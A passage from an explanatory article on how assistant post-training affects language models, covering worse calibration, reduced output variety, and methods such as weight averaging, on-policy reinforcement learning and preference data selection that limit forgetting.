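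OpenAI reported in its account of GPT-4 that post-training had made the model's calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether the training or the chat format causes this. They gave six open base models and their assistant versions questions from MMLU, a four-option exam, and used the probability of each option as the model's confidence. Without the chat format, the assistants were on average 3.7 percentage points more accurate than their base models, but their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.131 higher. The chat format added another 0.027. The increase from training alone ranged from slight in Llama 3.1 70B (0.057 to 0.080) to severe in Gemma 3 4B (0.062 to 0.384).

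The formula for the optimal result of reinforcement learning suggests one way this can happen. Suppose a model correctly assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two answers, and the reward model scores the more likely one just 0.1 points higher. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the optimum multiplies the odds between them by e⁵, or about 148. Odds of 1.5 to 1 become about 220 to 1, which raises the model's confidence above 99%. Its accuracy doesn't change, because the same answer is still the more likely one. Real training usually stops far short of the optimum, but it moves the odds in this direction.

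On this account, an assistant's probabilities are closer to a decision about what to reply than to a forecast. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked assistants to report their confidence in three ways, including as a percentage and on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The assistants were still worse calibrated than the base models with all three. The account may therefore be incomplete, since an assistant whose probabilities aren't forecasts might still be able to report its confidence when asked.

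Presenting a model's answer as the user's improved the model's calibration somewhat, without any retraining. Models were more confident in an answer when the conversation showed it as their own than when it showed the same answer as the user's. The difference averaged between 16 and 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked.

Another way to estimate an assistant's confidence is to sample several answers to the same question and measure how often they agree. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that for five Qwen3 models this worked better than taking confidence scores from the matching base models. So a well-calibrated base model isn't necessarily the best source of confidence scores for its assistant's answers.

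Developers also have little reason to fix the problem while benchmarks don't measure it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of an answer therefore raises its expected score by guessing.

### Variety of output

Assistants can do worse than their base models on tasks that need unpredictable answers. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses rock 60% of the time will lose 60% of games to an opponent who always plays paper. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that assistants became almost fully predictable in some states of such games. Assistants also favored 7 when asked for random numbers. Base models were more original in creative writing, where assistants tended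 to produce pleasant text. Models with better scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

It isn't settled which stage of training reduces variety. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) finds that answers to open-ended questions are already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds that the stage depends on the model. The reasoning model Think lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, while the conversational model Instruct lost most in DPO. A version that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept a median of 94% of the base model's variety. But it won only about half of its comparisons on creative writing, probably because its training didn't reward it, so this result doesn't show that a model can improve at writing and keep its variety.

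Less variety is sometimes harmless, because correct solutions to the same problem naturally resemble each other. After supervised fine-tuning, Think kept only 36% of the base model's variety on grade-school word problems, but it solved 92% of them. On harder geometry problems, it kept 54% of the variety and solved 50% of the problems. A drop in variety is therefore hard to interpret without also measuring quality.

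An assistant's lack of variety in stories or names matters more when someone needs many answers. A parent who asks once for a baby name may be happy with the assistant's most common suggestion, but a website that sends the same request for thousands of parents will recommend the same few names to all of them. Reward models usually score one answer at a time, so their scores don't reflect this repetition.

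### Reducing the tax

Developers can mix the old and new weights after training as well as mixing old text into it. For each parameter, they take

θ = α θ_before + (1 − α) θ_after,

with α between 0 and 1. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the tax grew as the reward rose, and that this simple average gave the best balance between the two among the methods it compared. Harmon and colleagues had less success with later models. Adding even a little of the base model made two of their three models worse, and the third improved only slightly. They suspect that their before and after versions had moved further apart than those in earlier work. Their models had specialized in code or reasoning, so the result may not apply to training from human feedback.

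The choice of training data also affects how much a model forgets. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time and measured how much their performance fell on others. Supervised training on a larger model's answers caused severe forgetting. Reinforcement learning achieved similar or better results on the new task in most cases, with little loss elsewhere. The advantage came from on-policy data, meaning answers that the model writes itself as training goes on. Removing the KL penalty usually made no difference. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

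Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve a model's abilities better than supervised training does, since InstructGPT lost more on SQuAD v2 from plain reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers to checkable tasks, whereas a reward model trained on people's rankings can also favor length or a chatty style, which on-policy training then reinforces. Their experiments also started from assistants, so they don't measure what the models had already lost in the first round of post-training.

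Preference data can also be selected to limit forgetting. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) filter out pairs of answers that seem likely to cause forgetting, such as pairs whose answers differ greatly in length or in the per-token probability the model already assigns them. Training on pairs with little difference in probability lowered average benchmark scores by 0.08 points, while training on pairs with much larger differences lowered them by 0.84 points. Both groups improved the model's agreement with human preferences by 3.33 points.

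For infilling, simulating people or generating many different ideas, the easiest remedy is often to use the base model. This is possible only if the developer has released it, and Binz and colleagues note that the largest recent Qwen models have no public base version. Ouyang and colleagues also foresaw that if the unaligned model is better at a task, people have a reason to use it, and they then lose the benefit of whatever safety training the assistant had.
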